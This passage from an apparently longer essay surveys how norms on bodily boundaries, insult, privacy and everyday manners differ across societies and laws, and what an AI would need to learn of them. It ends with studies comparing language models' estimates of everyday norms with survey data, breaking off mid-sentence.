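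The law on smacking children can differ between neighbouring towns. A parent in England who smacks a child lightly can plead reasonable punishment, a defence that Scotland abolished in 2020 and Wales in 2022. If the parent smacked a neighbour the same way, it would be a battery almost anywhere. Only the parental relationship makes the smack lawful, and the child has no say. An AI could lawfully advise parents in any country not to hit their children. But an AI that has to report crimes needs to know whether the family lives in England or Wales.

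### The parts of a bodily boundary

| Part | Everyday touch between adults | Medical treatment | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The person touched | The patient, the family or both | The child, though parents usually decide |
| Reach | The skin, things in the hand, and a distance that changes with the person and setting | The body and, in many places, news about it | Parents have more access, for longer in some societies |
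| Crossing acts | Touching a part of the body that is closed to that person | Any operation, even a successful one | Circumcising or smacking |
| Waiver | A close bond, a crowded street, a greeting | Consent, a relative's decision or an emergency | Parental consent, within limits that differ by country |
| Remedy | Backing away, an apology or damages | Damages or prosecution | Prosecution in some countries, nothing in others |

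In every society discussed here, people need an excuse to kill, maim or beat an adult who is a full member. The anthropologist Donald Brown's *Human Universals* (1991), which draws on a much wider range of ethnography, lists bans on murder and rape among the things found in every known society. Requiring an excuse would rule out nothing if any reason counted as one, but it does mean that an attacker has to justify himself to others, while someone who leaves people alone never has to.

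Who counts as a "full member" and what counts as an "excuse" depend on local norms. Until 1991, English law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because it treated marriage as permanent consent. Enslaved people and outsiders have often had less protection than members, and children still do. Communities that scar young people's faces at initiation regard the rite as the excuse for doing so.

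An AI could avoid these disputes by extending the protection to everyone. If it never struck, cut or restrained anyone who hadn't agreed to it, except to prevent serious harm, it would respect the most serious bodily boundaries everywhere while knowing hardly any local norms. A robot porter or cleaner could manage with little more than this rule and a habit of backing away from people. A surgical robot would also need to know whose agreement counts, because its work involves cutting people.

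## Insult and offence to a person's standing

A chatbot can't hit anyone, but it can insult someone in any reply. A norm-independent rule is also hardest to apply to insults, because words that humiliate someone in one place can be a joke, or even good manners, in another. Judith Jarvis Thomson's view of distress would leave most insults out of such a rule, whereas Roman lawyers put insult in the same class as assault and forced entry into a home.

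### Iniuria

The Romans called this wrong *iniuria*. Much of what survives about it is in the Digest, a collection of older legal writings that the emperor Justinian published in 533. Under one Roman statute, victims could sue anyone who struck them, beat them or forced a way into the house where the victim was living, even as a guest. The jurist Labeo, who wrote around the start of the first century AD, held that people commit iniuria with their hands or with words, and that it harms the victim's body, dignity or good name. Bryen (2018), in *Labeo's iniuria*, translates his examples as hitting someone, taking away a woman's chaperone, and testing someone's chastity. To see the loss of a chaperone as an injury, an observer had to know what it meant for a respectable Roman woman to be seen alone.

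Other examples depended even more on convention. The English translation hosted by Université Grenoble Alpes lists wearing mourning or filthy clothes and letting one's hair or beard grow among the acts that could bring another person into disrepute. Romans did this to show the public that somebody had wronged them, but an observer who didn't know the convention could not have recognized the insult from appearance alone.

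The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits, offered a remedy against loud abuse "contrary to good morals". Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, explains in the Digest that "good morals" means those of the community, not those of the offender. He seems to be repeating an earlier jurist's view, probably Labeo's. The translation is Samuel Scott's, and the university warns in *The Digest or Pandects of Justinian* (1932) that it falls short of scholarly standards in places, but the Latin here, *huius civitatis*, clearly means "of this city" or "of this community".

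The gloss is narrower than it looks on its own, because the phrase belongs to an edict on abuse shouted by a crowd, as Bryen's translation of the preceding lines shows. Bryen thinks Labeo wanted to keep most other harsh speech out of court so that leading Romans could still argue freely under the emperor Augustus. Labeo held, for example, that someone who blocked a statue in another man's honour committed no iniuria, even if he meant it as an insult.

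Relying on the community's morals also left some people with little protection. A freed slave could not complain that his former owner had insulted him or struck him lightly. A man who accosted a young woman committed a lesser offence if she was dressed as a slave. An AI that learned these norms perfectly would also learn that it was acceptable to humiliate certain people.

Labeo told a story to explain why the praetors stopped using a fixed penalty for iniuria. A rich man named Lucius Veratius liked to slap free men in the face. A slave followed him with a purse and paid each victim 25 *asses*, the small sum that an ancient statute prescribed. The praetors responded by having judges assess the damages in each case. Historians disagree about whether this happened, but the praetors' reasoning in the story resembles that of the Wisconsin judges who upheld heavy damages for hauling a mobile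 home across the Jacques' field.

### Modern insult laws

Scotland and South Africa still have a version of the Roman action. According to Brown (2020) in *O Tempora! O Mores! The Place of Boni Mores in Dignity Discourse*, the claimant must have felt affronted and the conduct must offend society's good morals. Brown denies that people in all places and times share one idea of dignity, but thinks they can all recognise an affront to their own society's idea of it. That idea can change quickly. British tabloids exposed public figures as gay throughout the twentieth century, but by its end their readers had come to find such intrusion offensive. A model trained on old newspapers could easily learn the earlier standard.

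Other countries differ on whether the law should punish insults at all:

| Country | What the law punishes | Usual maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Showing disrespect by words, gestures or acts, even in private | One year in prison, or two if the insult is public or involves an assault |
| Japan | Insulting someone in public without alleging any particular fact | One year in prison since July 2022. Before that, less than 30 days' detention or a fine of less than 10,000 yen |
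| France | Insulting someone without provocation | A fine of 12,000 euros in public and 38 euros in private |
| United States | Almost nothing, apart from face-to-face insults likely to start a fight | Varies by state |

Japan raised its penalty for insult after the death of Hana Kimura, a 22-year-old wrestler who had appeared in a reality television series. She killed herself in 2020 after many people abused her online, and two of the men who had abused her paid fines of only 9,000 yen each. The case is a reason not to assume that mistakes about insult are always minor, and it shows how damage can build up when many people each cross a boundary slightly.

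German courts need context to apply the insult statute, section 185 of the criminal code. In its *Decision of 20 March 2012* (2012), the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt am Main held that wording alone does not determine whether a statement attacks someone's honour. It overturned the conviction, although it agreed that the defendant had insulted someone. The law can protect people whom few would defend. After a man swore at the gunman during a mass shooting in Munich in 2016, somebody filed a complaint for insult. The gunman was dead by then, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the complaint would have stood a better chance if his family had filed it.

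The American approach is clearest in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". They stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the service. A jury awarded Snyder's father $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million. The US Supreme Court ruled for the picketers by eight votes to one because they were speaking about public matters in a public place. It also objected that asking jurors whether the picketing was "outrageous" would let them punish speech because of their own tastes or views.

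This comes close to rejecting Ulpian's gloss, since jurors would naturally judge outrageousness by their community's morals. But the Court called the picketing hurtful and did not suggest that Americans found it acceptable. An AI that inferred manners from what the law permits would badly misjudge how Americans expect people to behave at a funeral.

The American legal historian James Whitman traces much of this difference to social rank. In *Enforcing Civility and Respect* (2000), he argues that German insult law grew out of the honour that aristocrats and officers once defended by duelling, and that ordinary Germans gradually gained a right to the same respect. According to The Left Berlin's *Inciting Hatred and Slinging Insults*, Whitman describes the law as punishing "disrespect or lack of respect". In his account, Germans became equal by all gaining high standing, while Americans did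 more to abolish the idea of high standing. His account explains the laws well, but it is weaker evidence about daily life, because people can be courteous without a law requiring it.

### Pictures and names

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), Whitman found a related difference of emphasis in privacy law. French and German law mainly protects dignity, including control over how one appears in public, while American law mainly protects liberty, especially from the state and inside the home. One of his examples is the French novelist Alexandre Dumas, who posed for photographs with the actress Adah Menken in the 1860s and then objected when the photographer sold them. A Paris court held that even someone who had tacitly agreed to publication could withdraw that consent, so an AI that treated consent as permanent would have misjudged the case.

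German law has required a person's consent to publish their portrait since 1907, with exceptions such as news and crowds. New York law is much looser. The artist Philip-Lorca diCorcia photographed Erno Nussenzweig, an Orthodox Jew, in Times Square without his knowledge, then exhibited the picture and sold prints. Nussenzweig believed this violated a religious ban on graven images. In 2006 a New York court dismissed his claim because the state's privacy statute covers only advertising and trade, and the photograph was art.

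In the Arab Gulf states, publishing someone's picture without permission is taboo and illegal, according to the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*. In 2019 police in Dubai arrested a person who had filmed a man sitting on the front of a woman's car to stop her driving away. The video had spread widely online, so the case doesn't show that filming the man and giving the recording only to the police would have been wrong. The German rule shows that the Gulf differs less sharply from most Western countries than the Open University suggests. They differ more in whose standing a picture affects.

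The Open University draws on interviews by Norah Abokhodair and Sarah Vieweg, who found that people in the Gulf often described privacy as a duty to their families. One man stopped using Facebook for six months after a change in the site's settings exposed a picture of his sister with her hair uncovered and a friend "liked" it. We can't tell from his embarrassment how she felt. Other men felt ashamed if their friends knew their mothers' names. A bank's chatbot could therefore offend a Saudi customer by asking for his mother's maiden name as a security question.

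In many Aboriginal communities in Australia, people avoid saying a dead person's name for months or years, and often avoid pictures and recordings of them too. In parts of central Australia, people use a substitute name such as Kumanjayi, sometimes also for living people who share the dead person's name. Practices differ between communities, and families can lift the restriction. After the Yolngu singer Gurrumul died in 2017, his family allowed the public use of his name and image. A chatbot asked to write a tribute would need to know whether the family had given permission, which it couldn't learn from a dictionary of offensive words.

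### Insults that show friendship

In *On Joking Relationships* (1940), the British anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown described relationships in which custom allows or requires one person to tease another, who must not take offence. The teasing may be mutual or go only one way. He cited Ruth Landes's account of the Ojibwa of North America, among whom cross-cousins (the children of a brother and a sister) made vulgar jokes at each other's expense when they met. People thought cousins who didn't do this were boorish.

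Radcliffe-Brown thought such customs helped people who were tied together but had separate interests, such as a man and his wife's relatives. They could prevent quarrels by keeping a respectful distance, as many societies require between a man and his mother-in-law, or by agreeing to treat hostile words as play. His theory is hard to test because it could explain both extreme politeness and extreme rudeness as ways of keeping the peace. Even so, the customs he described are a problem for any system that moderates messages, because a system that deletes abuse without knowing how the sender and recipient are related will delete some insults that are meant as greetings.

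The !Kung of the Kalahari used insults to lower a person's standing, unlike playful insults, which leave it intact. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), the anthropologist Richard Lee recalls buying the largest ox he could find for a Christmas feast. For days people told him it was a bag of bones and would leave them hungry. When they butchered it, they found plenty of fat but kept joking about how thin it was. A man named Tomazo explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat may come to think of himself as a chief, so people call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle." A good hunter is also supposed to belittle his own kill.

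Lee's story comes from one feast in one group, though he described the practice more generally in later work. The practice is the opposite of what most English-speaking readers would expect. A model that congratulated a !Kung hunter on his kill would have encouraged the pride that his neighbours were trying to prevent.

### Words and reactions

The emotional character of strong insults seems to vary less across cultures than the words used. For *Taboo language across the globe* (2024), Sulpizio and colleagues asked 1,046 people in 17 countries, speaking 13 languages, to list taboo words, and had other participants rate them. In every language the words were mostly very unpleasant, highly arousing and rare in writing, but countries differed considerably in how taboo and how offensive people found particular words. Participants rated the words on their own, so the ratings don't show how people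 react when one cousin says them to another.

People who agree on what a word means can still react to it very differently. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested this in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996) with white male University of Michigan students who had grown up in the North or the South of the United States. In each of three experiments, an accomplice bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called them "asshole".

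| What the researchers measured | Southerners | Northerners |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted students whom observers judged more angry than amused | 85% | 35% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, after the insult | 79% | 33% |
| Rise in cortisol without an insult | 42% | 39% |

In the third experiment, another accomplice, a very large man, then walked towards each student down a narrow corridor. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about 2.7 metres away, but insulted southerners waited until he was about 0.9 metres away. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

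Both groups knew what the word meant, but the southerners seem to have felt a greater loss of standing and a greater need to restore it. The samples had only 83 to 173 students, and southerners who choose a northern university may be unusual, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for whole regions. In *A Bumpy Train Ride*, IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci (2007) tried a similar bump and insult on Dutch train passengers. Men who held strongly to honour norms were angrier afterwards than men who didn't. This supports the general idea, but the study involved only 42 men and compared individuals rather than regions, so it was not a repeat of the American experiments.

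### A rule against contempt

Someone who favours a norm-independent rule could reply that all these societies share one, "do not express contempt", and that only the ways of expressing contempt vary. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun offers some support in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000), where she argues that civility communicates respect and can do so only through conventions that others recognise. The rule fits the Ojibwa cousins, who neither feel nor express contempt, and the Munich complaint, since the man was plainly expressing contempt for the gunman.

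The rule fits other cases badly. A tribute that names a dead man too soon may be full of admiration, and the picture of the Saudi man's sister expressed nothing about her. If "contempt" covered any disregard for what people hold dear, the rule would only require an AI to avoid whatever the people around it count as disrespectful. That is close to Valentini's duty to respect other people's commitments, which an AI can't follow without learning what those commitments are.

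Historians disagree about whether the Romans had a rule against contempt. *Nascitur ex contumelia* (Drevikovsky, 2023) examines every use before 300 AD of *contumelia*, the word the jurists used to define iniuria, and concludes that it meant degradation by Roman standards of status and hierarchy, whatever the offender's attitude. Bryen thinks Labeo had in mind the Greek idea of *hybris*, a deliberate wish to degrade someone, and Brown favours a similar translation. If Drevikovsky is right, a Roman could commit iniuria without any contempt, and a judge would have had to know the victim's rank to recognise it. His reading suits AI better in one respect, because a language model may have no attitudes, so a useful rule for it has to concern how its words affect a person's standing among readers.

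A ban on contempt would also forbid too much. In 2016 the German comedian Jan Böhmermann read out an obscene poem about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Turkey. Erdoğan could demand a prosecution for insult like anyone else, and a separate provision specifically protected foreign heads of state (Library of Congress, 2017). Prosecutors dropped the case, and Germany later repealed the special protection. An AI that refused to express contempt on anyone's behalf could not have helped write the poem, and would probably refuse milder satire of people in power. Labeo's ruling on statues protects a related freedom, because someone who declines to honour a politician may well mean to show contempt for him.

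The rule is still useful because it gives an AI a reason not to mock people unprompted, and a purpose to look for behind an unfamiliar custom. But the AI must still learn every part of the boundary. The boundary may belong to one person or a family, and in Rome a single insult to a married woman could give claims to her, her father and her husband. It may cover a mother's name or a dead man's photograph, and people may cross it with a word, a beard or a compliment. Kinship can permit teasing, but a cousin's right to tease may not extend to the cousin's friends. Remedies also vary. A German judge may excuse both sides if someone returns an insult on the spot, while a Roman who let an insult pass could not sue over it later.

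A chatbot that speaks only for itself can avoid most of these problems by addressing strangers formally, teasing people only if they invite it, and leaving out relatives' names and pictures that it doesn't need. It may sound stiff, but people don't expect it to be as familiar as a relative. Its job is harder when it writes, translates or moderates for other people. If an AI interpreter had turned the !Kung's insults about Lee's ox into compliments, he would have gone on thinking his gift had impressed them.

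## How much societies agree, measured

Anthropologists and lawyers tend to write about cases that surprise them, so examples like the !Kung insults and the three laws on Anna's bicycle probably make societies look more different than they are. To estimate how much an AI would have to learn, researchers need to ask people in many places the same questions, or search the records of many societies for the same things.

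Agreement should be easiest to find on the core wrongs of unprovoked violence, theft, and cheating. Robinson and Kurzban (2007) argue in *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* that people's intuitions about these wrongs are specific, nuanced, and shared across cultures.

### Ranking twenty-four crimes

Paul Robinson, a law professor, and Robert Kurzban, a psychologist, wrote short descriptions of 24 crimes and asked people to rank them by how much punishment the offender deserved. *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013) quotes two of the descriptions. In one, a man takes two whole pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet for a friend. In the other, a man kidnaps, tortures and kills a child.

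The rankings agreed almost perfectly, according to Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*. They report a statistic called Kendall's *W*. If *m* people rank *n* cases, it is

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

To find *S*, one adds up the ranks each case received, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average. *W* is 1 if everyone gives the same order and close to 0 if people rank at random. It was 0.95 for the crimes, about as high as when people compare the brightness of groups of spots. It is typically 0.52 when readers of travel magazines rank eight destinations, and it was 0.095 when economists ranked twenty economics journals.

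But people can disagree a good deal and still produce a *W* of 0.95. Suppose a large group agrees only on how to sort the 24 crimes into four levels of seriousness, with six crimes in each, and everyone orders the crimes within a level at random. *W* would still be about 0.94. The crimes ranged from taking pies to murdering a child, so people could produce a high *W* by agreeing only on broad levels.

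*Putting Desert in Its Place* reports a partial repeat with 530 people and 12 of the crimes, arranged in pairs. Among participants who saw the original descriptions, between 75 and 94 per cent agreed on which crime in each pair was worse. They agreed much less on the sentences. For a baby's death in a car, about 95 per cent of answers fell between two weeks in prison and the death penalty. Adding one fact could also reverse a ranking. Most participants thought stealing a microwave was worse than stealing a drill, but most of those told that the drill thief had already served time for a similar theft thought the opposite.

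The claim about other cultures rests mainly on older surveys. Jones and colleagues cite Graeme Newman's *Comparative Deviance* (1976), which compared six countries and found "general agreement in ranks across all countries".

In *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (2010), Robinson, Jones and Kurzban say they built the 24 cases only from principles they expected nearly everyone to accept, for example that hurting a person is worse than damaging property. In one case, they had the thief take a clock radio from a car because people roughly agree on what one is worth. They would expect less agreement if he had taken the ashes of the owner's father. They also found that people disagree widely about drunk driving, date rape, prostitution and abortion.

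Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) reply in *A Core of Agreement* that this method leaves out the questions people fight over, which are about what counts as theft, rape or murder. Americans disagree, for example, about whether squatters have property rights and whether friends may share music files. This criticism matters a great deal for AI because a robot often has to decide whether taking something would be theft, and seldom whether a theft is worse than a beating.

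### What ethnographers wrote down

Ethnographies, the descriptions that anthropologists write after living among a people, cover many more societies than surveys do. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used ethnographic records of 60 societies to test the theory that morality consists of ways of solving problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, dividing things fairly, and respecting prior possession. Of the 962 passages they found about the moral value of these behaviours, 961 described the behaviour as good, so *Trust and Cooperation* is very nearly right to summarise the results as uniformly positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner.

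This is strong evidence that people in many societies approve of respecting property, but it shows very little about what they count as property. The Mbendjele let anyone demand a hunter's meat but charge for the right to perform a ritual, and they would fit the theory as well as the English do. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* adds that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity, which are involved in many rules about food, sex and the body.

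Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, in every region. A word count can show that an ethnographer discussed property when writing about morality, but not who owned what or whether a visitor had to ask before using something.

Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, looked for violations and punishments in 131 mostly non-industrial societies, using one ethnography for each. They did not code theft or violence in general. They searched for five other kinds of violation:

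| Violation | Share of ethnographies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Adultery | 59% |
| Breaking religious rules | 31% |
| Breaking rules about food | 25% |
| Rape | 17% |
| Cowardice in war | 7% |

These percentages describe what was written in books, so they don't show that 83 per cent of the societies permitted rape. An ethnographer may not have heard about a rape, or may have been writing about something else. Garfield and colleagues found that longer books were more likely to mention punishments of every kind, and they found only one case of a book explicitly denying that people used a particular punishment. An AI trained on such records would have to avoid assuming that an act was permitted because no punishment was recorded.

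Societies can share a rule but differ in whom it applies to and who enforces it. Garfield and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 116 societies, in which 53 condemned extramarital sex for both sexes and another 50 condemned it only for women. Nearly all could be said to have a rule against adultery, but in many a wife had no comparable claim against her husband. The Tarahumara of Mexico called taking someone's spouse "robbery", and their officials tried people for it. On the Pacific island of Tikopia, people thought the response was up to the wronged spouse, perhaps with help from relatives.

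Punishments varied with how people lived. Damaging an offender's reputation was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that didn't store food, while fines and other material penalties were more common in societies that stored food. Shared ancestry between cultures explained at most about 17 per cent of the variation in any type of punishment, so an AI shouldn't assume that two peoples with related languages and histories punish the same act in the same way.

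### Accidents

People who agree that a death or a theft is bad may still disagree about whether intent matters. Barrett and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 321 people in ten societies, using stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and breaking a food taboo. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues summarise the results in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment across societies*. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine judged deliberate acts much more harshly than accidental ones. Herders in Namibia and villagers in Fiji judged the two about equally bad in most kinds of case, and equally deserving of punishment. The other six societies fell in between. Societies also differed in how much they excused people who acted in self-defence, out of necessity or while insane.

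With about 32 people per society, the study can't place any society precisely on this scale. Later research in Fiji also found that people there give intentions some weight, for example by judging a failed attempt to harm someone as somewhat bad. But the ethnographic record suggests that the Fijian and Namibian results fit a wider pattern. Curtin and colleagues searched that record and found that holding people responsible for harm regardless of intent was common around the world. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, for example, any killing, even an accidental one, required the victim's clan to kill the killer or another male of the killer's clan.

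Curtin and colleagues think kinship explains much of the difference. Where people depend on large, tightly connected families, they can't easily choose new partners, so it is less useful to work out whether someone meant well. Judging by outcomes may also help keep peace within the group. Their measure of how strongly kinship organises a society predicted how much its members relied on intentions, but ten societies are a small sample for testing such a theory.

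If a delivery robot accidentally breaks a fence in Los Angeles, its operator might reasonably begin by explaining that it was an accident. In a village where outcomes matter more, that explanation could sound like an attempt to avoid paying. The robot can have the same rule against breaking fences in both places, but its operator needs to know what people in each place expect after one is broken.

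### If the chief allows it

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed a way to tell moral rules from conventions. In his view, pupils may call a teacher by her first name if the school allows it, but hitting a classmate is wrong even if the school allows it. People supposedly see rules about harm, rights and justice as applying everywhere and always, regardless of authority. Asking someone whether an act would still be wrong if the authorities permitted it therefore comes close to asking whether they think it is wrong independently of any norm. Even if everyone said yes, an AI might still need local knowledge to recognise the act.

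Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, put Turiel's claim to 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. Participants heard seven stories in which a man:

- steals a stranger's money
- beats his wife without provocation
- injures a friend who had hurt him by accident
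- cheats a stranger in a market
- spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief
- bribes a witness so that an innocent man is punished
- rapes a woman he doesn't know

On average, 95 per cent of participants rated each act as "bad" or "extremely bad". This is some of the best evidence that people agree on core wrongs, because it includes societies with little exposure to television, courts or universities. But the researchers made the cases as clear as they could, so the result, like the crime rankings, shows agreement on obvious examples of theft and cheating.

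Fessler and colleagues then asked participants to judge each act again, supposing that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it happened long ago, or that it happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they were distant in time or place. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, while in the other three the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Fessler and colleagues conclude that moral judgement is parochial, meaning it responds mostly to what matters here and now.

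Piazza and Sousa disputed this in a 2016 reply, *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*. They have a good case, because someone who moves from "extremely bad" to "bad" still thinks the act is wrong. Participants also answered the three follow-up questions in a fixed order, right after giving their first opinion, and some may have felt they were supposed to change it. The experiment does count against the strong claim that authority and distance make no difference to how people see such wrongs, but it gives an AI no reason to help with a beating because a chief has approved of it.

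### Headphones at a funeral

The largest study of ordinary manners is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours, such as arguing, singing, flirting and eating, in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a party. Each participant rated some of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". On average, about 54 people in each society rated each combination.

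The 150 combinations of behavior and situation fell in a similar order of appropriateness in every society studied. Ratings varied much more between situations than between societies. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, Eriksson points out that people across the world think it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street.

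People also largely agreed on why someone might object to a behaviour. They considered kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless. Eriksson and colleagues split the societies in half by their moral values and compared how often people in each half gave each reason. The correlations between the halves were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

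The researchers divided the societies using a measure they call individualistic morality. It is based on people's answers to nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. A society scores high if its people put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Ethiopia scored lowest, at −1.9, and Sweden highest, at 1.3. Societies with higher scores were more permissive overall, and the score accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in overall permissiveness among the 71 societies in the main analysis.

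The 57 per cent figure applies to each society's average over all the behaviours and situations, so it doesn't mean that one number explains 57 per cent of what an AI would need to know about manners. Even for that average, knowing a society's score reduces the typical error of a guess by only about a third, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation.

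Societies could also rank all 150 combinations in the same order and still disagree about which are acceptable. An extra point on the morality score goes with a rating about 0.28 points higher. If people worldwide rate an act 0.3 points below the middle of the scale on average, this relationship would put it about 0.8 points below the middle in Ethiopia and just above the middle in Sweden.

### Twenty years of change

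Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a survey from 2000–2003 that asked about 12 of the same behaviours in the same situations. The main comparison covers 22 societies. The table shows the behaviours that changed most, on the six-point scale.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 21 of 22 |
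| Eating | +0.28 | 19 of 22 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 of 22 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 of 22 |

Most norms hardly changed, and those that did tended to move in the same direction nearly everywhere. An AI that relied on the older survey would still get the general order right, but it would be too strict about crying and too lenient about flirting. The mistake about flirting matters more for boundaries, because flirting can impose on someone else.

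The morality measure did not predict all of these changes. Eriksson and colleagues expected the world to become more individualistic and therefore more tolerant of vulgar behaviour. Norms about vulgar behaviour became stricter instead, perhaps because people now see it as a way of upsetting others. So a formula that describes differences between societies at one time may not predict how they will change. Two surveys are also too few to show whether the changes were gradual or recent.

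### A table or a pattern

An AI could learn these norms as a table with a row for each society and a column for each combination of behaviour and situation. With 90 societies and 150 combinations, the table has 13,500 cells. A designer who filled it in by survey would need dozens of people to rate each cell, and would need a new survey for every society added.

The alternative is to learn the pattern. In simplified form, the model that Eriksson and colleagues fitted predicts the rating of behaviour *b* in situation *x* in society *c* as

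$$\hat A_{xbc}=\bar A_{xb}+m_c\left(\beta_0+\beta_1V_b-\beta_2I_b-\beta_3I_{xb}-\beta_4N_{xb}\right)$$

Here $\bar A_{xb}$ is the worldwide average for that combination, and $m_c$ is the society's score for individualistic morality. $V_b$ and $I_b$ measure how vulgar and how inconsiderate people find the behaviour in general. $I_{xb}$ and $N_{xb}$ measure how much more inconsiderate or senseless it seems in that situation than in others. All $\beta$ terms are positive, and $\beta_0$ is the 0.28 mentioned above. A more individualistic society is therefore more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour, but the difference shrinks or reverses for behaviour that bothers other people.

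This takes 150 shared averages, some shared figures on why people object, and one morality score per society, fewer than 600 numbers in all. A new society would add one number to the pattern and 150 to the table. Nine questions about moral dilemmas would be enough to estimate its morality score. A second number, for how permissive the society is overall, would correct much of the remaining error.

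The shortcut misses exceptions. If people in one country are relaxed about everything except eating on the bus, the formula will wrongly predict that they are relaxed about that too. It will fail most badly for rules with a particular local history, such as the avoidance of a dead person's name in many Aboriginal communities, which nobody could derive from a worldwide average and a score for individualism. Visitors often most need to know about exceptions like these, because they are hard to guess from experience at home.

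The table and the pattern also describe averages within a society. A rating near the middle of the scale may mean that everyone is mildly unsure, or that half the people approve and half are offended. An AI that has learned only the average cannot distinguish these cases, so it has no basis for deciding when to ask.

### What the survey left out

The survey measured manners in public, and its list of behaviours has little to do with personal boundaries. The list omits entering a house, borrowing a tool and opening a refrigerator, and kissing on the mouth is the only behaviour on it that involves touching someone. Studies of touch and preferred distance have covered more than forty countries, but the ownership experiments covered far fewer societies, and no comparable survey has covered entering land and homes.

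The choice of questions probably raised agreement. Eriksson and colleagues asked local researchers to report any behaviour or situation that was not relevant in their society, which is sensible in a worldwide survey but favours things that exist everywhere. Libraries, cinemas and job interviews also spread around the world along with many of their rules, so agreement on how to behave in a library is less surprising than agreement on how to approach a neighbour's camp would be.

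Some of the gaps are where norms may differ most. To satisfy local ethics committees, the researchers left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. They also left out of the published analysis the questions that varied who was acting or watching, including the person's gender, and plan to report those separately. Boundaries often depend on who is involved. For example, a sister may be allowed to open a bedroom door when a male guest is not, and a cousin may be allowed to make a joke that would be an insult from a stranger.

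The participants were not typical of their societies either. At least 55 per cent were students, the average age was 27, and almost all answered online. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 passed the attention checks, although the main results stayed the same when the researchers excluded the rest. Students and non-students had very similar scores for individualistic morality, and the samples' values matched those in representative national surveys fairly well. This is reassuring about values, but it doesn't show that a student in Addis Ababa would give the same answers about manners as a farmer two hundred kilometres away. Students in different countries may also resemble one another more than older people in those countries do.

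A survey of boundaries would also need to cover more combinations. People can't judge whether someone may take food from a kitchen without knowing whose kitchen it is, who is taking the food, and what the owner has said. Including just five relationships between the two people would raise the number of combinations from 150 to 750 for each society, and that still leaves out how people give permission or make amends. A few shared patterns might predict most of the answers, but the evidence from funerals and buses can't establish that.

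## What current AI models know about local norms

Leading AI models can closely predict how appropriate Americans find everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports a test in which four models estimated the average American rating of 555 everyday scenes, such as running at a football game, on a scale from 0 (least appropriate) to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any human participant did. GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98 per cent of participants. The comparison favoured the models, because they were predicting an average while the people were giving their own opinions.

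Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. The six models they tested still clearly beat the average person. People tended to call a scene entirely right or wrong even when asked what the population thought. But each person made different mistakes, so averaging many people's estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging several models helped little because the models made the same mistakes. In the 2025 test, for example, three of the four models rated the appropriateness of reading in church much too low. The participants may have had hymn books and scripture in mind, while the models' ratings may have reflected reading a novel.

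### Ninety societies

An AI that works in many countries also has to know how their norms differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested four models' knowledge of these differences against the survey of 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in 90 societies. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the name of a society and a scene, such as arguing at a party, and asked for the average rating people there would give it, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each model answered every question five times.

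For each scene, they measured how widely the model's estimates spread across societies and divided this by the spread of the survey's averages:

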